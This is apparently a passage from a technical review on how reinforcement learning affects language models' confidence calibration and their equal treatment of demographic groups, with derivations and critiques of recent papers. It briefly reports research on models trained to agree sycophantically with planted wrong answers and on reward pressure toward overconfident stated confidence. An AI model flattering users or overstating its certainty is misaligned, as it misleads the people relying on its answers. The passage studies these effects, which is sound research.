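Developers often train reasoning models using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a final answer gets a reward of 1 if it matches a known solution and 0 if it doesn't. Even when this reward is correct on every response, it gives the policy no incentive to state its confidence honestly, because a right answer gets 1 whether the policy claims to be 60% or 100% sure. Among responses with the same reward, the exact optimum keeps the reference policy's proportions, as it does with padded and unpadded answers. If the reference policy exaggerated its confidence, the optimized policy does too.

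A *proper scoring rule* gives the best expected score to a forecaster who states the true probability. One example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 or 0. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract it from the usual reward. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, their reward is

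c − (q − c)².

For an answer that is right with probability p, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)².

The average reward is highest when the stated confidence q equals p, the probability that the answer is right. That reward is p², which grows with p, so the policy does best if it gives the answer most likely to be right and states its confidence honestly. An answer with a 70% chance of being right earns 0.49 on average if the policy states 70% and 0.40 if it states 100%.

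The reward must keep its correctness term. With the Brier penalty alone, an honest policy with probability p of being right earns −p(1 − p) on average, which is zero both for a certainly right answer and for a certainly wrong one. The policy could therefore get a perfect score by giving absurd answers with 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues also warn against replacing the Brier score with the logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule. An honest policy would then earn p + p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p) on average, which is negative when p is between 0 and about 0.65. In that range, the policy would do better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence, which earns 0.

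The derivation treats correctness as random, but any given answer to a question is either right or wrong. A network that could learn every training question separately would give the right answers with 100% confidence. Intermediate confidence is optimal only because the network can't distinguish some of its right answers from wrong ones, and p is the share of right answers among those it can't distinguish.

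Calibration after optimization also depends on how the reference policy states its confidence. Suppose it states 100% for 99% of its answers and 60% for the rest, and an answer has a 60% chance of being right. Stating 60% receives 0.16 more reward than stating 100%. At β = 0.1, this raises the frequency of 60% statements from 1% to only 5%, but at β = 0.01 they become almost universal. Training also has to sample the accurate confidence before it can reinforce it. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) finds that a narrow range of stated confidence restricts exploration in this way. Supervised training beforehand to broaden the range improved calibration across 16 benchmarks.

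Other recent methods keep the scoring rule but change how the policy expresses its confidence. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses confidence that the policy states during its reasoning. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) computes confidence directly from the network, because sampling a written number adds noise to training.

The training algorithm can make a policy miscalibrated even when the reward is a proper scoring rule. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether disrupting one gene would strongly affect a particular measurement in cells. The reward was the logarithmic score, which is safe here because the policy only predicts, so it can't raise its reward by deliberately giving a wrong answer. GRPO produced an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.29. PPO produced 0.04, as did GRPO without the division by the standard deviation of the rewards.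 Accuracy was 67–68% for all three, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference.

A group of two samples shows why the division matters. Suppose an event happens 70% of the time, and the policy samples predictions of 70% and 90%. When the event happens, the 90% prediction scores higher, so its normalized score is +1 and the other's is −1. When the event doesn't happen, the signs switch. The 90% prediction therefore averages 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4, and training reinforces it. Without the division, it scores 0.13 above the group's average when the event happens and 0.55 below when it doesn't. That averages −0.08, so training correctly discourages it.

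### Reward models that favour confident wording

Learned reward models may encourage overconfidence. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, added random confidence scores, either high (7–10) or low (0–3), to pairs of preferred and rejected responses. When they compared two copies of the same response, reward models consistently favoured the high-confidence copy, even if the response was a rejected one. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found a related bias in an open reward model, which scored plain wording at 4.0, emphatic wording at 0.8 and hedged wording at −1.9. Its bias was therefore mainly towards leaving confidence unmentioned.

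Leng and colleagues propose two fixes. One, PPO-M, fine-tunes the reward model so that it prefers high stated confidence on preferred responses and low stated confidence on rejected ones. It needs no new human labels. The other, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone. It removes the stated confidence s, scores the remaining text to get r, and uses the reward

r + 2(r − average)(s − 0.5),

where s runs from 0 to 1 and the average is a running average of recent scores. A response that scores 1 point above average gains a point if it states full confidence and loses a point if it states none.

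Both fixes, PPO-M and PPO-C, were tested on Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, the expected calibration error (ECE) of Llama's stated confidence was 0.21 before PPO. It was 0.22 after PPO with the biased reward model and some prompts that asked for confidence, 0.12 after PPO-M, and 0.05 after PPO-C. Accuracy was about 77% with each of the three methods.

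But neither fix is a proper scoring rule. The PPO-C reward is linear in the stated confidence s, so the best choice is always full confidence or none, never 70%. PPO-M trains the reward model only on which of two confidence levels is better. If either fix makes stated confidence more moderate, this may be because training stops well before the optimum. PPO-C also compares each score with an average over many prompts, so the arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores can make a good answer count as below average.

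Leng and colleagues' results also show that the bias reaches the policy when training prompts ask for confidence. They compared Llama's ECE before and after PPO on six test sets with two styles of prompt, for 12 comparisons in all. Ordinary PPO, in which no training prompt asked for confidence, reduced ECE in 9 of the 12, although they describe its overall effect as a loss of calibration. When a quarter of the single-turn training prompts asked for confidence, PPO with the same reward model increased ECE in 9 of the 12. This makes sense, because a preference for high numbers can affect training only if the responses contain numbers. Other terms in the reward can also raise stated confidence, as Lamparth and colleagues' length penalty did.

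### Measurements before and after training

Early measurements mostly concerned token confidence in models trained on human feedback. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) found that such a policy looked very miscalibrated, while the language models it came from were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. OpenAI reported the same pattern for GPT-4 in 2023. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared sampling confidence in three versions of Mistral-7B. The pre-trained model and a version fine-tuned on example responses were better calibrated than a version further trained with DPO, which was significantly miscalibrated. The proposed explanation is that pre-training and supervised fine-tuning both minimize a proper scoring rule, the logarithmic score of the next token, and DPO doesn't.

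When a policy is trained with verifiable rewards, its calibration error can fall even as it becomes more overconfident. Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that the answers to many questions were uncertain, then measured the model's stated confidence on HotpotQA and six other datasets.

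| Model | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Accuracy on other datasets | ECE on other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| right/wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| with Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Training on the right/wrong reward raised the model's average stated confidence from about 93% to close to 100%, both on HotpotQA and on the other datasets. These averages are the sum of accuracy and ECE, which equals average confidence if a model is overconfident at every level. The trained model's Brier scores, 0.37 and 0.46, match its shares of wrong answers, as they would if it always claimed to be certain. ECE rose on the other datasets and fell on HotpotQA only because accuracy there rose by 23 points.

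Exactly optimizing the right/wrong reward would not have changed the stated confidence for any given answer. This run had no KL penalty, and the model was never asked for its confidence during training, so the increase in stated confidence must be a side effect of learning to answer. The Brier term prevented this increase with almost no loss of accuracy, though an ECE of 0.21 on other datasets is still high.

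*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports token confidence, stated confidence and AUROC for Qwen3-8B trained with GRPO on mathematics. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so at 0.5 confidence is useless for telling them apart. The figures below are averages over five benchmarks.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
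|---|---|---|
| ECE of token confidence | 0.311 | 0.248 |
| AUROC of token confidence | 0.796 | 0.749 |
| ECE of stated confidence | 0.435 | 0.372 |
| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.609 | 0.532 |

ECE fell again as accuracy rose, by about 11 points. But Ma and colleagues conclude that training makes overconfidence worse, because another measure rose from 0.312 to 0.362 for token confidence. This measure includes only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. By the formula they give, it can't be larger than ECE, but after training it is. They may have averaged over only the answers in overconfident bins, in which case a rise doesn't mean more overconfidence overall. For stated confidence, the same measure fell from 0.426 to 0.363. The drop in AUROC is clearer evidence of damage, since after training stated confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

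They also argue that accuracy and calibration are fundamentally in conflict. If an overconfident model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, a step that raises accuracy also raises average confidence. But their proof treats accuracy as a fixed target, even though the same step raises it. By the covariance rule, a weak step raises average confidence by the increase in accuracy times the gap in mean confidence between right and wrong answers. That gap is at most 1, so accuracy rises at least as fast as confidence and average overconfidence shrinks. This calculation assumes that each response's confidence stays fixed, so training can still worsen calibration by changing it.

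There may still be a conflict in practice. When Ma and colleagues used the reward of Damani and colleagues, accuracy on AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems, was 32.8%, compared with 40.0% for ordinary GRPO. Average accuracy over five benchmarks was about 1 point lower. Ma and colleagues' own method rewards the answer and the stated confidence separately, and applies each reward only to the relevant tokens. It reached 60.8% accuracy with an expected calibration error of 0.128, compared with 56.5% and 0.139 for the combined reward.

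There is only weak evidence that rewarding a policy for agreeing with false statements damages its calibration. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with a reward of 1 for agreeing with a planted wrong answer and −1 for contradicting it, plus a bonus for words that express certainty. After 750 steps, the expected calibration error of token confidence on 1,000 multiple-choice questions was 0.103, compared with 0.097 for the original model. Despite the paper's title, calibration did not differ significantly from that of the original model (p = 0.38) or a model fine-tuned on correct trivia answers (p = 0.41). The experiment can't rule out a moderate effect, because the 95% intervals are about 5 percentage points wide and there was only one model of each kind. Sahoo suggests that the model resisted the training, since it had corrected the planted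 answer in two of three sampled prompts beforehand.

### Can rescaling repair the damage?

Some researchers think the damage is shallow, because a simple adjustment to the policy's probabilities can restore calibration. In the 2022 study of models trained on human feedback, a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed calibration on three tests. With two possible answers, a temperature of T divides the log-odds by T.

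The double-counting example shows why this can work. At β = 0.1, a temperature of 5.7 brings the policy's confidence back from 99% to 70%. On questions where the reference policy and the reward model both gave the likelier answer 90%, the same temperature gives 86%, which is close to the original. A single temperature nearly works for both because the reward model agreed with the reference policy, and optimization multiplied the log-odds by similar factors. If the reward model had scored a false answer higher, no temperature would change which answer the policy favours. According to the 2022 study, more intensive training might also cause distortions that a temperature can't fix.

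Several later results support rescaling for token confidence. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) used a pre-trained model to guide the rescaling, without labelled answers. For a Llama-3.1-8B model trained with supervised fine-tuning and DPO, this reduced ECE from 25.2% to 5.4%. In *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that the size of the shift varies, so they predict a separate temperature for each token. They report improvements of 10–50% over earlier methods.

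Sahoo then fitted a more flexible adjustment to 200 labelled questions, which reduced the sycophantic model's ECE to 0.042, compared with 0.037 for the model trained on trivia and 0.060 for the original. Sahoo interprets the gap between 0.042 and 0.037 as lasting damage, but it is far smaller than the uncertainty in such estimates, and the original model did worse than both.

As with reward-model scores, good calibration after rescaling doesn't prove that the confidence is informative. In *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026), rescaling GPT-5-mini's stated confidence on one dataset reduced ECE from 0.329 to 0.031, but the Brier score only fell from 0.337 to 0.235, slightly better than the 0.25 it would get by always saying 50%. The paper didn't compare the model with its version before reinforcement learning, so training may not be the cause.

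AUROC is a better test of whether the damage is shallow, because it depends only on the order of the confidence levels, so order-preserving rescaling can't change it. In the study by Ma and colleagues, the AUROC of token confidence fell only from 0.796 to 0.749, so most of the information remained available for rescaling. In the HotpotQA model that Damani and colleagues trained on the right/wrong reward, token confidence had an AUROC of 0.72 and stated confidence 0.50. Rescaling could therefore make token confidence useful, but could only turn stated confidence into a constant. On mathematics, even token confidence had an AUROC of just 0.52.

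A separate model can still recover some of the missing information from the policy's written solutions. Damani and colleagues trained a second 7-billion-parameter model to predict whether each solution was right. It had an AUROC of 0.78 and an ECE of 0.10 on mathematics, but its ECE rose to 0.33 on other kinds of questions. Ma and colleagues had less success with a small classifier that used only statistics about token probabilities. They concluded that training had distorted the model's internal representations, but the classifier's limited inputs could also explain this result.

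Rescaling token probabilities also does little for users who judge confidence by the wording of an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* tested models at the highest available temperatures, and they were still more likely to use phrases expressing certainty than phrases expressing doubt.

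## Equal treatment of groups

A language model can be accurate and well calibrated on average but still give some groups of people worse answers or describe some groups in a more stereotyped way. Developers often try to prevent this by requiring parity from the reward model. "Parity" can refer to at least four properties, and optimization affects each differently.

### Four properties called parity

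*Equal accuracy* means that the reward model picks the better of two responses equally often for every group of users or annotators. Many reward models don't meet this standard. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola et al., 2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. The models scored the texts as written, mostly in mainstream American English, and again after a rule-based translation into African American Language, a variety of English that many Black people in the US and Canada speak. Every model was less accurate on the translated texts, by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 models.

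In one case, the prompt asked for the PIN of a partner's iPhone. One reward model ranked a refusal above a response that gave out a PIN when the exchange was in mainstream English, but reversed the ranking after the translation. Strong optimization against such scores would push the policy towards opposite answers for the two groups of users.

Even if the reward model were equally accurate for each group, the groups could get different results, because accuracy counts all pairs equally, while optimization moves the policy toward the top-ranked responses. Suppose each prompt has four possible responses, which make six pairs, and the reward model misranks one pair for each group. For group 1 it swaps the two worst responses, and for group 2 it swaps the two best. It is 83% accurate for both groups, but strong optimization gives group 1 the best response and group 2 the second best.

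*Equal average reward* means that responses about different groups have the same average score. For example, a prompt might ask for a story about a surgeon, and the policy can make the surgeon a man or a woman. Equal averages keep the share of women steady only at the start of optimization. If stories about men have more varied scores, stronger optimization makes men more common, as happened with the two Gaussian types of response.

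Equal averages mean even less when the groups appear in different prompts, because each prompt's scores include an arbitrary constant. This caveat applies to *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026), which gave ten reward models the same reasoning problems and answers, with each problem written in both standard American English and African American English. Average scores differed significantly between the dialects for eight of the ten models. They were 0.43 points higher for standard English on algorithm problems and 0.14 points higher for African American English on planning problems.

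Adding a constant to every score on prompts in one dialect would produce the same kind of difference without affecting any policy. The difference also changed sign between two versions of a reward model, one built on Llama 8B before instruction tuning and one after. This is unsurprising, because comparisons don't determine the difference. The dialect of a prompt affects training only if it changes the gap between the scores of two answers to that prompt.

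Mire and colleagues also compared the scores of paired texts in mainstream English and African American Language. All 17 models scored the mainstream English texts higher than their rule-based translations. On 2,365 pairs that people had written or translated, only 6 models significantly favoured mainstream English, and 9 significantly favoured African American Language, so awkward wording may partly explain the low scores of the rule-based translations. However, the researchers scored the human-written texts without a prompt, which is an unusual input for a reward model.

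*Independence* means that, on each prompt, the whole distribution of scores is the same for every group. It is the strongest of the conditions on the reward model. If the scores of surgeon stories don't depend on the surgeon's gender, the average of exp(r/β) is the same for stories about men and stories about women. By the covariance rule, both shares then stay exactly the same at any β, and best-of-n doesn't change them either, for the same reason. Independence therefore preserves any disparity that the reference policy already has. If the surgeon is a man in 80% of the reference policy's stories, the surgeon is also a man in 80% of the optimized policy's stories.

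The condition has to hold on each prompt separately. Suppose the reference policy writes about women half the time, both for nurses and for engineers. The reward model gives 1 to stories about female nurses and male engineers, and 0 to the rest. Across both prompts, half the stories about each gender score 1, so a pooled test shows no dependence of reward on gender. In the optimized policy's stories at β = 0.2, 99.3% of nurses and 0.7% of engineers are women, although the overall share of women is still 50%.

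*Equal outcomes* means that the policy itself produces the same result for every group, such as the same rate of good answers. Users experience this property directly, but no parity condition on the reward model alone guarantees it.

### Differences inherited from the reference policy

When the group is part of the prompt, as with a user's dialect or name, the log-odds rule separates two sources of unequal outcomes. Suppose every prompt has a good and a bad answer, and let d₁ and d₂ be the amounts by which the good answer outscores the bad one for groups 1 and 2. Subtracting the rule for group 2 from the rule for group 1 gives

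difference in log-odds after = difference in log-odds before + (d₁ − d₂)/β.

A reward model that treats the groups identically has d₁ = d₂, which removes only the last term. The reference policy's original difference remains, so the ratio between the two groups' odds of a good answer is the same at every β. The gap in percentage points can still grow or shrink, as it did for the groups that started at 10% and 2%.

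A policy can treat groups substantially differently before optimization begins. Yang measured how much accuracy nine open models lost on reasoning problems when the wording changed but the meaning didn't. Rewriting the problems in African American English lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points, while random typing errors and translations into other languages lowered it by between 0.04 and 1.2 points. Training such a model against a reward model that ignores dialect would not, by itself, remove the disadvantage.

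To equalize outcomes, the reward model must favour the good answer more strongly for the group that starts with lower odds of receiving it. The extra amount is β times the initial difference in log-odds, so no fixed set of scores can equalize outcomes at every β unless the reference policy already treats the groups equally. A developer would have to tune the scores to one value of β or penalize the disparity in the policy's own behaviour.

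Ouyang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reward Fairness in RLHF*, make score gaps more equal across all kinds of data. They treat reward as a resource to share out, and note that this kind of fairness differs from the absence of social bias. They worry that a rejected response to one prompt may outscore the preferred response to another. This has no effect on the exactly optimal policy, because each response competes only with others to the same prompt. Their method compares gaps within prompts, so it can affect the policy. But if the gaps became fully equal, the reward model would no longer distinguish narrow preferences from overwhelming ones, and differences inherited from the reference policy would remain.

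### Does fairness transfer from the reward model to the policy?

The most ambitious claim about parity comes from Choi and colleagues, who call their method Fairness Aware Reward Optimization. Each comparison in their training data carries a sensitive attribute, such as gender, and an attribute that may legitimately matter, such as age. From the two scores they compute the probability that the reward model assigns to the annotator's choice. They then constrain this probability in one of three ways:

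- *Demographic parity* requires the same average for every group.
- *Equalized odds* requires the same average for every group among the comparisons that the reward model ranks correctly, and also among those that it ranks incorrectly.
- *Counterfactual fairness* requires the same average for every group among people who share the permitted attribute, such as people of the same age. (The name usually refers to a stronger condition, that the result for an individual would be the same if that person had belonged to another group.)

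Training alternates between fitting the reward model to the comparisons, with a weighted penalty for each violated constraint, and raising the weights of the constraints the model still violates. To limit the number of constraints, the method compares every group with a single anchor group instead of comparing all pairs.

Choi and colleagues prove a small upper bound on the constraint violation that remains on new data. The bound includes a term for imperfect optimization and one for sampling error, which depends on the size of the smallest group. The proof assumes convexity, which neural networks don't have, so it doesn't strictly cover a reward model built from a language model. In practice, the constraint still reduced the parity gap from 0.037 to 0.007 on census data about employment, with slightly better accuracy and calibration.

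Their transfer theorem states that a policy trained against a fair reward model is at least as fair, within a small slack, as one trained against an ordinary reward model with the same reference policy and β. The proof starts from the fact that a larger score gap between two answers produces a larger gap between their probabilities, and concludes that a smaller disparity in the reward model must produce a smaller disparity in the policy.

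This step fails because the starting fact is about two answers to the same prompt with a fixed reference policy, while a disparity between groups compares different prompts. The reference policy may do much worse on one group's prompts than on the other's.

Suppose two groups are equally common. People in group 1 prefer the good answer 60% of the time, and people in group 2 prefer it 90% of the time. The reference policy gives the good answer to group 1 50% of the time and to group 2 only 10% of the time. An ordinary reward model fit to these preferences scores the good answer 0.41 points higher than the bad one for group 1 and 2.20 points higher for group 2. At β = 1, the optimized policy gives the good answer to group 1 60% of the time and to group 2 50% of the time, because group 2's larger score gap offsets most of its disadvantage under the reference policy.

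If the reward model must instead use one preference probability for both groups, the best fit is 75%. The policy then gives the two groups good answers 75% and 25% of the time, so the gap grows from 10 to 50 percentage points. Choi and colleagues' equalized-odds constraint imposes this requirement here. Among the comparisons that the reward model ranks correctly, the constraint makes the average probability of the annotator's choice the same for both groups, and in this example that average is the fitted probability of the good answer.

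Their demographic-parity constraint does even more damage. If the fitted probability of the good answer is p, the average probability of the annotator's choice is 0.6p + 0.4(1 − p) for group 1 and 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) for group 2. The average for group 1 can't exceed 60%, because its choices split 60/40. Matching the two averages therefore requires a much lower p for group 2 than the data justify. The best fit is about 0.68 for group 1 and 0.54 for group 2. At β = 1, the policy gives good answers 68% of the time for group 1 and 12% for group 2, a gap of 56 points.

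| Reward model | Groups 1 and 2 at β = 1 | Gap | Groups 1 and 2 at β = 0.25 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 60%, 50% | 10 points | 84%, 99.9% | 16 points |
| one common probability | 75%, 25% | 50 points | 99%, 90% | 9 points |
| demographic parity | 68%, 12% | 56 points | 95%, 19% | 77 points |

Without optimization, the gap is 40 points. At β = 0.25, a common probability reduces it to 9 points. The gap is larger with the ordinary reward model, which overcorrects at this β, so that group 2 gets more good answers than group 1. Parity in the reward model can therefore make outcomes more or less equal, depending on β. In this example, β = 1 is the worst value for the common-probability reward because it puts the two groups' log-odds equally far from zero on opposite sides, where a fixed difference in log-odds produces the largest gap in percentage points.

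A narrower version of the theorem holds. If the reference policy treats the groups equally and the good answer has the same lead for both, the optimized policy treats them equally at every β. But giving both groups the same lead is often inaccurate. In the example, the shared probability of 75% is wrong for both groups, whose actual rates are 60% and 90%. When groups differ in how strongly they prefer the good answer, a reward model can't be calibrated for each group and also give both the same probability.

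### A limit based on KL divergence

Choi and colleagues also limit how much less fair the policy can become than the reference policy. If Δ is the largest difference between groups, their bound is

Δ(optimized policy) ≤ Δ(reference policy) + √(2 · KL).

The square root equals 1 at a KL divergence of 0.5 nats, which aggressive training easily exceeds. Two rates can't differ by more than 1, so the bound rules out nothing beyond that point. It therefore doesn't support their conclusion that even aggressive training can't make fairness arbitrarily worse.

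The bound is also too low for small groups. It comes from Pinsker's inequality and uses the KL divergence averaged over all prompts, while Δ compares rates measured within each group. If a group supplies a share p of the prompts, and training changes the policy only on those prompts, the KL divergence within the group is KL/p. With p = 5% and an overall KL divergence of 0.02 nats, the group's KL divergence is 0.4 nats, which is enough to raise the rate of some behaviour in this group from 50% to 91%. If everyone else's rate stays at 50%, the difference between groups grows by 41 points, although the bound allows only 20. For two groups of equal size, the bound is correct.

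A developer who monitors only one KL figure for the whole training run could therefore miss a large change for a minority of users. Computing KL separately for each group's prompts would reveal it.

### Tests that select answers

Choi and colleagues tested their reward models on BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about people from different social groups. Some of the questions are ambiguous, so the right answer is that there isn't enough information. The bias score for these questions measures how far a model's answers follow stereotypes. For Gemma-2-2b, a small open model, the score was originally 14.73. It fell to 6.81 with the demographic-parity constraint, 12.96 with equalized odds, and 10.55 with counterfactual fairness. Accuracy on the ambiguous questions changed by only about a point.

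The improvements were smaller for the other two language models. The best of the three constraints reduced the score from 11.91 to 9.01 for Phi-3-Mini and from 11.44 to 8.04 for Qwen-2.5-1.5B.

Because the reward model only selected answers, the results don't show what happens to a policy after training against the scores. The BBQ comparison is also with the original language models, not with reward models trained on the same data without a fairness constraint, so some of the reduction in bias might come from the preference data. The transfer theorem's comparison remains untested.

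*Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models* (2025) also uses a reward model for selection. It samples 32 chains of reasoning for each decision and gives more weight to those that a fairness reward model scores highly. The largest improvement came on a set of online comments grouped by religion. The equalized-odds gap, which here compares error rates between groups, fell by more than ten percentage points from a starting value above 60, while accuracy rose by about four points. The method only reweights sampled reasoning, so it can't reach a fair decision that none of the 32 samples contains.

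### When people disagree about the same prompt

A prompt often doesn't show which group the user belongs to, even when different groups want different answers. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A and 40% prefer answer B. A calibrated reward model scores A 0.41 points higher than B. If the reference policy chooses A and B equally often, the optimized policy chooses A 60% of the time at β = 1 but 98% of the time at β = 0.1. If the 40% who prefer B are all one group, that group gets its preferred answer only 2% of the time at β = 0.1.

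In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) use *preference collapse* to mean the extreme case in which the policy almost entirely ignores a minority's preference. They emphasize that the training objective causes the problem, so it remains even if the reward model represents human preferences perfectly.

The reference policy can distort the result even at β = 1. If the reference policy gives A 90% of the time, the optimized policy gives A 93% of the time. If it gives A only 10% of the time, the optimized policy gives A 14% of the time, even though most people prefer A.

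Collapse is a problem when the question is about taste or politics, because a policy that gives A nearly every time misrepresents what people think. But if A is a correct answer and B is a common mistake, giving A nearly every time is better than matching the 60/40 split.

Choi and colleagues' demographic-parity constraint wouldn't help here. If members of one group always choose A and members of the other always choose B, the average probability of the annotator's choice is p for one group and 1 − p for the other. These are equal only when p is 50%, so the reward model must give A and B the same score, and optimization then leaves the reference policy unchanged.

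Xiao and colleagues instead replace the KL penalty with a term that rewards variety. The policy maximizes the average of r(x, y) − log π(y|x), so the optimal policy gives each answer a probability proportional to exp(r(x, y)). If there are two answers and their scores differ by 0.41, their probabilities are 60% and 40%, whatever the reference policy was.

When they applied this directly to OPT-1.3B, the model stopped writing natural sentences. Nearly all strings of tokens are meaningless, and without the reference policy in the objective, little stops the policy from producing them. They therefore used the new term only for responses to which the reference policy gives at least a minimum probability, and kept the usual penalty for the rest.

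To test this version, they measured the KL divergence between how the policy and the reward model divide probability between two responses to the same prompt. It was 1.57 for Llama-2-7B, compared with 2.23 after standard training, and 0.68 for OPT-1.3B, compared with 1.16. The policies matched the reward model better but were still far from an exact match.

A policy that matches the reward model exactly on individual responses could still misrepresent people's opinions, because some opinions can be worded in more ways than others. Suppose 60% of people prefer opinion A to opinion B, and the reward model scores each wording of A 0.41 points above B. If the policy can express A in three ways and B in only one, it will give A 82% of the time, even though the relative probabilities of any two responses are right.

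Another approach is to fit separate rewards to different kinds of preference instead of averaging conflicting ones. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) tests this in a controlled setting without noise. Overall accuracy at matching preferences rose from 46.9% to 67.9%, and the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups shrank from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points. In practice, a developer would also need a way to tell which kind of preference applies to each user.

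### Group bias before and after training

Experiments that measure models before and after training show that group bias can increase, though not always because of the reward. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, trained four language models with up to 7 billion parameters on a general set of human comparisons. They tested whether the models agreed with 1,152 stereotyped statements about 24 demographic groups. The agreement rate rose from below 40% to above 80% with both PPO and DPO.

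Most of this increase came from supervised fine-tuning, which trained the models to imitate preferred responses before any optimization with PPO or DPO. Li and colleagues suspect that the models had become generally more willing to agree with users. Since every statement in the test was a stereotype, the results can't separate a general tendency to agree from prejudice. The average score also doesn't show whether the change was larger for some groups than for others.

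In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) tested OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, at each stage of its training. They prompted it for stories about people in 15 occupations without specifying gender, then recorded the gender of the person in each story. Compared with the pre-trained model, the odds that the person was a woman were 2.31 times as high after supervised fine-tuning, 2.77 times as high after DPO, and 3.14 times as high after training on tasks with checkable answers.

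Again, most of the shift came before any optimization against a reward. The two later stages together multiplied the odds by only about 1.4, and the confidence intervals for the three stages overlap heavily. Part of the shift might be due to the prompts, because the pre-trained model continued a first-person description, while the later versions received instructions.

Despite this shift, occupational stereotypes remained. Multiplying the odds by 3.14 raises women's share from 50% to 76%, but from 2% to only 6%. The model can therefore still associate an occupation almost entirely with men even as its overall share of women rises well above the real one. Gadhia and colleagues report that the model overrepresented women relative to US employment figures in all but the most male-dominated occupations. Their statistical model assumes that training multiplies the odds equally for every occupation,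 so the estimated odds ratios can't show whether the stereotypes weakened or strengthened.

The fine-tuning data don't explain the increase, because words for women were only 7.7% more common than words for men, and mentions of the selected occupations were mostly male. Under the covariance rule, the stages that used preferences or rewards could have caused the increase if stories about women had other qualities that the training favoured. Gadhia and colleagues didn't test this.

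When the prompts did state the person's gender, training also changed how varied the stories were. Before training, stories about women were more varied in content than stories about men. Afterward, stories about men were more varied, because their variety had increased much more. A test that only counted men and women would not have detected this.

The clearest evidence that optimizing against a reward model can create group differences comes from Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on 10,000 prompts from conversations that didn't mention people, so that the reference policy would treat groups almost identically. They then trained it with GRPO against an open reward model, using pairs of prompts that differed only in race (Black or white) or gender (female or male), where the difference was irrelevant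 to the request.

Over 1,000 training steps, the reward on separate prompts rose, but the policy treated the groups less equally. Its yes/no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, depended more on the person's demographic description. Three language models also rated its open-ended responses as less consistent in advice, tone and assumptions about people's abilities.

To find out what the policy had learned, Demir and colleagues took responses written for one group and changed the demographic words to refer to the other. Under each prompt, they compared the scores of these altered responses with those of responses written for that prompt. The scores were almost the same before training, but afterwards the responses written for the prompt scored higher. The policy had learned to answer the groups differently, in ways that matched how the reward model scored responses under each prompt.

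The reward model tended to score responses higher when the prompt mentioned a white person or a man, and this bonus was larger for responses that the policy had written for such prompts. Mentioning a group therefore changed how responses compared with one another, which makes d₁ and d₂ unequal. A bonus that was the same for every response to a prompt would cancel, so it could not have produced this result.

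A slight difference of this kind can have a large effect, as with the small bonus for padding. Suppose a reward model scores a warm reply 0.1 points above a direct one when the prompt mentions a woman, and 0.1 points below it when the prompt mentions a man. If the reference policy gives both kinds of reply equally often, the optimal policy at β = 0.05 replies warmly to 88% of prompts that mention a woman and 12% of those that mention a man. GRPO, which largely ignores the size of score gaps, could magnify an even smaller difference.

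Demir and colleagues used one policy and one reward model, so it is uncertain how often training has this effect. They also tried four ways of comparing the paired prompts during training. All four slowed the growth of the differences, but none kept the policy as even-handed as it had been before GRPO.

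## Invariance to length, style and other irrelevant features

Demir and colleagues traced unequal treatment of groups to slight differences in how a reward model compared responses. The same arithmetic applies to features of the response itself, such as its length, formatting or how confident it sounds. Developers usually want the reward model to be invariant to these features. Exact invariance survives any amount of optimization, but it guarantees less about the policy than it may seem to. Real reward models are also only approximately invariant.

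### What an invariant reward preserves

The log-odds rule holds for any two responses y and y′ to the same prompt. Written as a ratio, it is

π_opt(y)/π_opt(y′) = π_ref(y)/π_ref(y′) · exp((r(y) − r(y′))/β).

If the two scores are equal, the last factor is 1, so an invariant reward neither adds a preference for one version nor removes one that the reference policy already had.

If the scores differ by at most ε, the ratio changes by a factor of at most exp(ε/β) in either direction. With ε = 0.2 and β = 0.05, that factor is e⁴, or about 55, so an even split can become 98% to 2%. A comparison test would show only a 55% predicted preference at that gap. To keep an even split between 40% and 60% at β = 0.05, the scores must agree to within 0.02.

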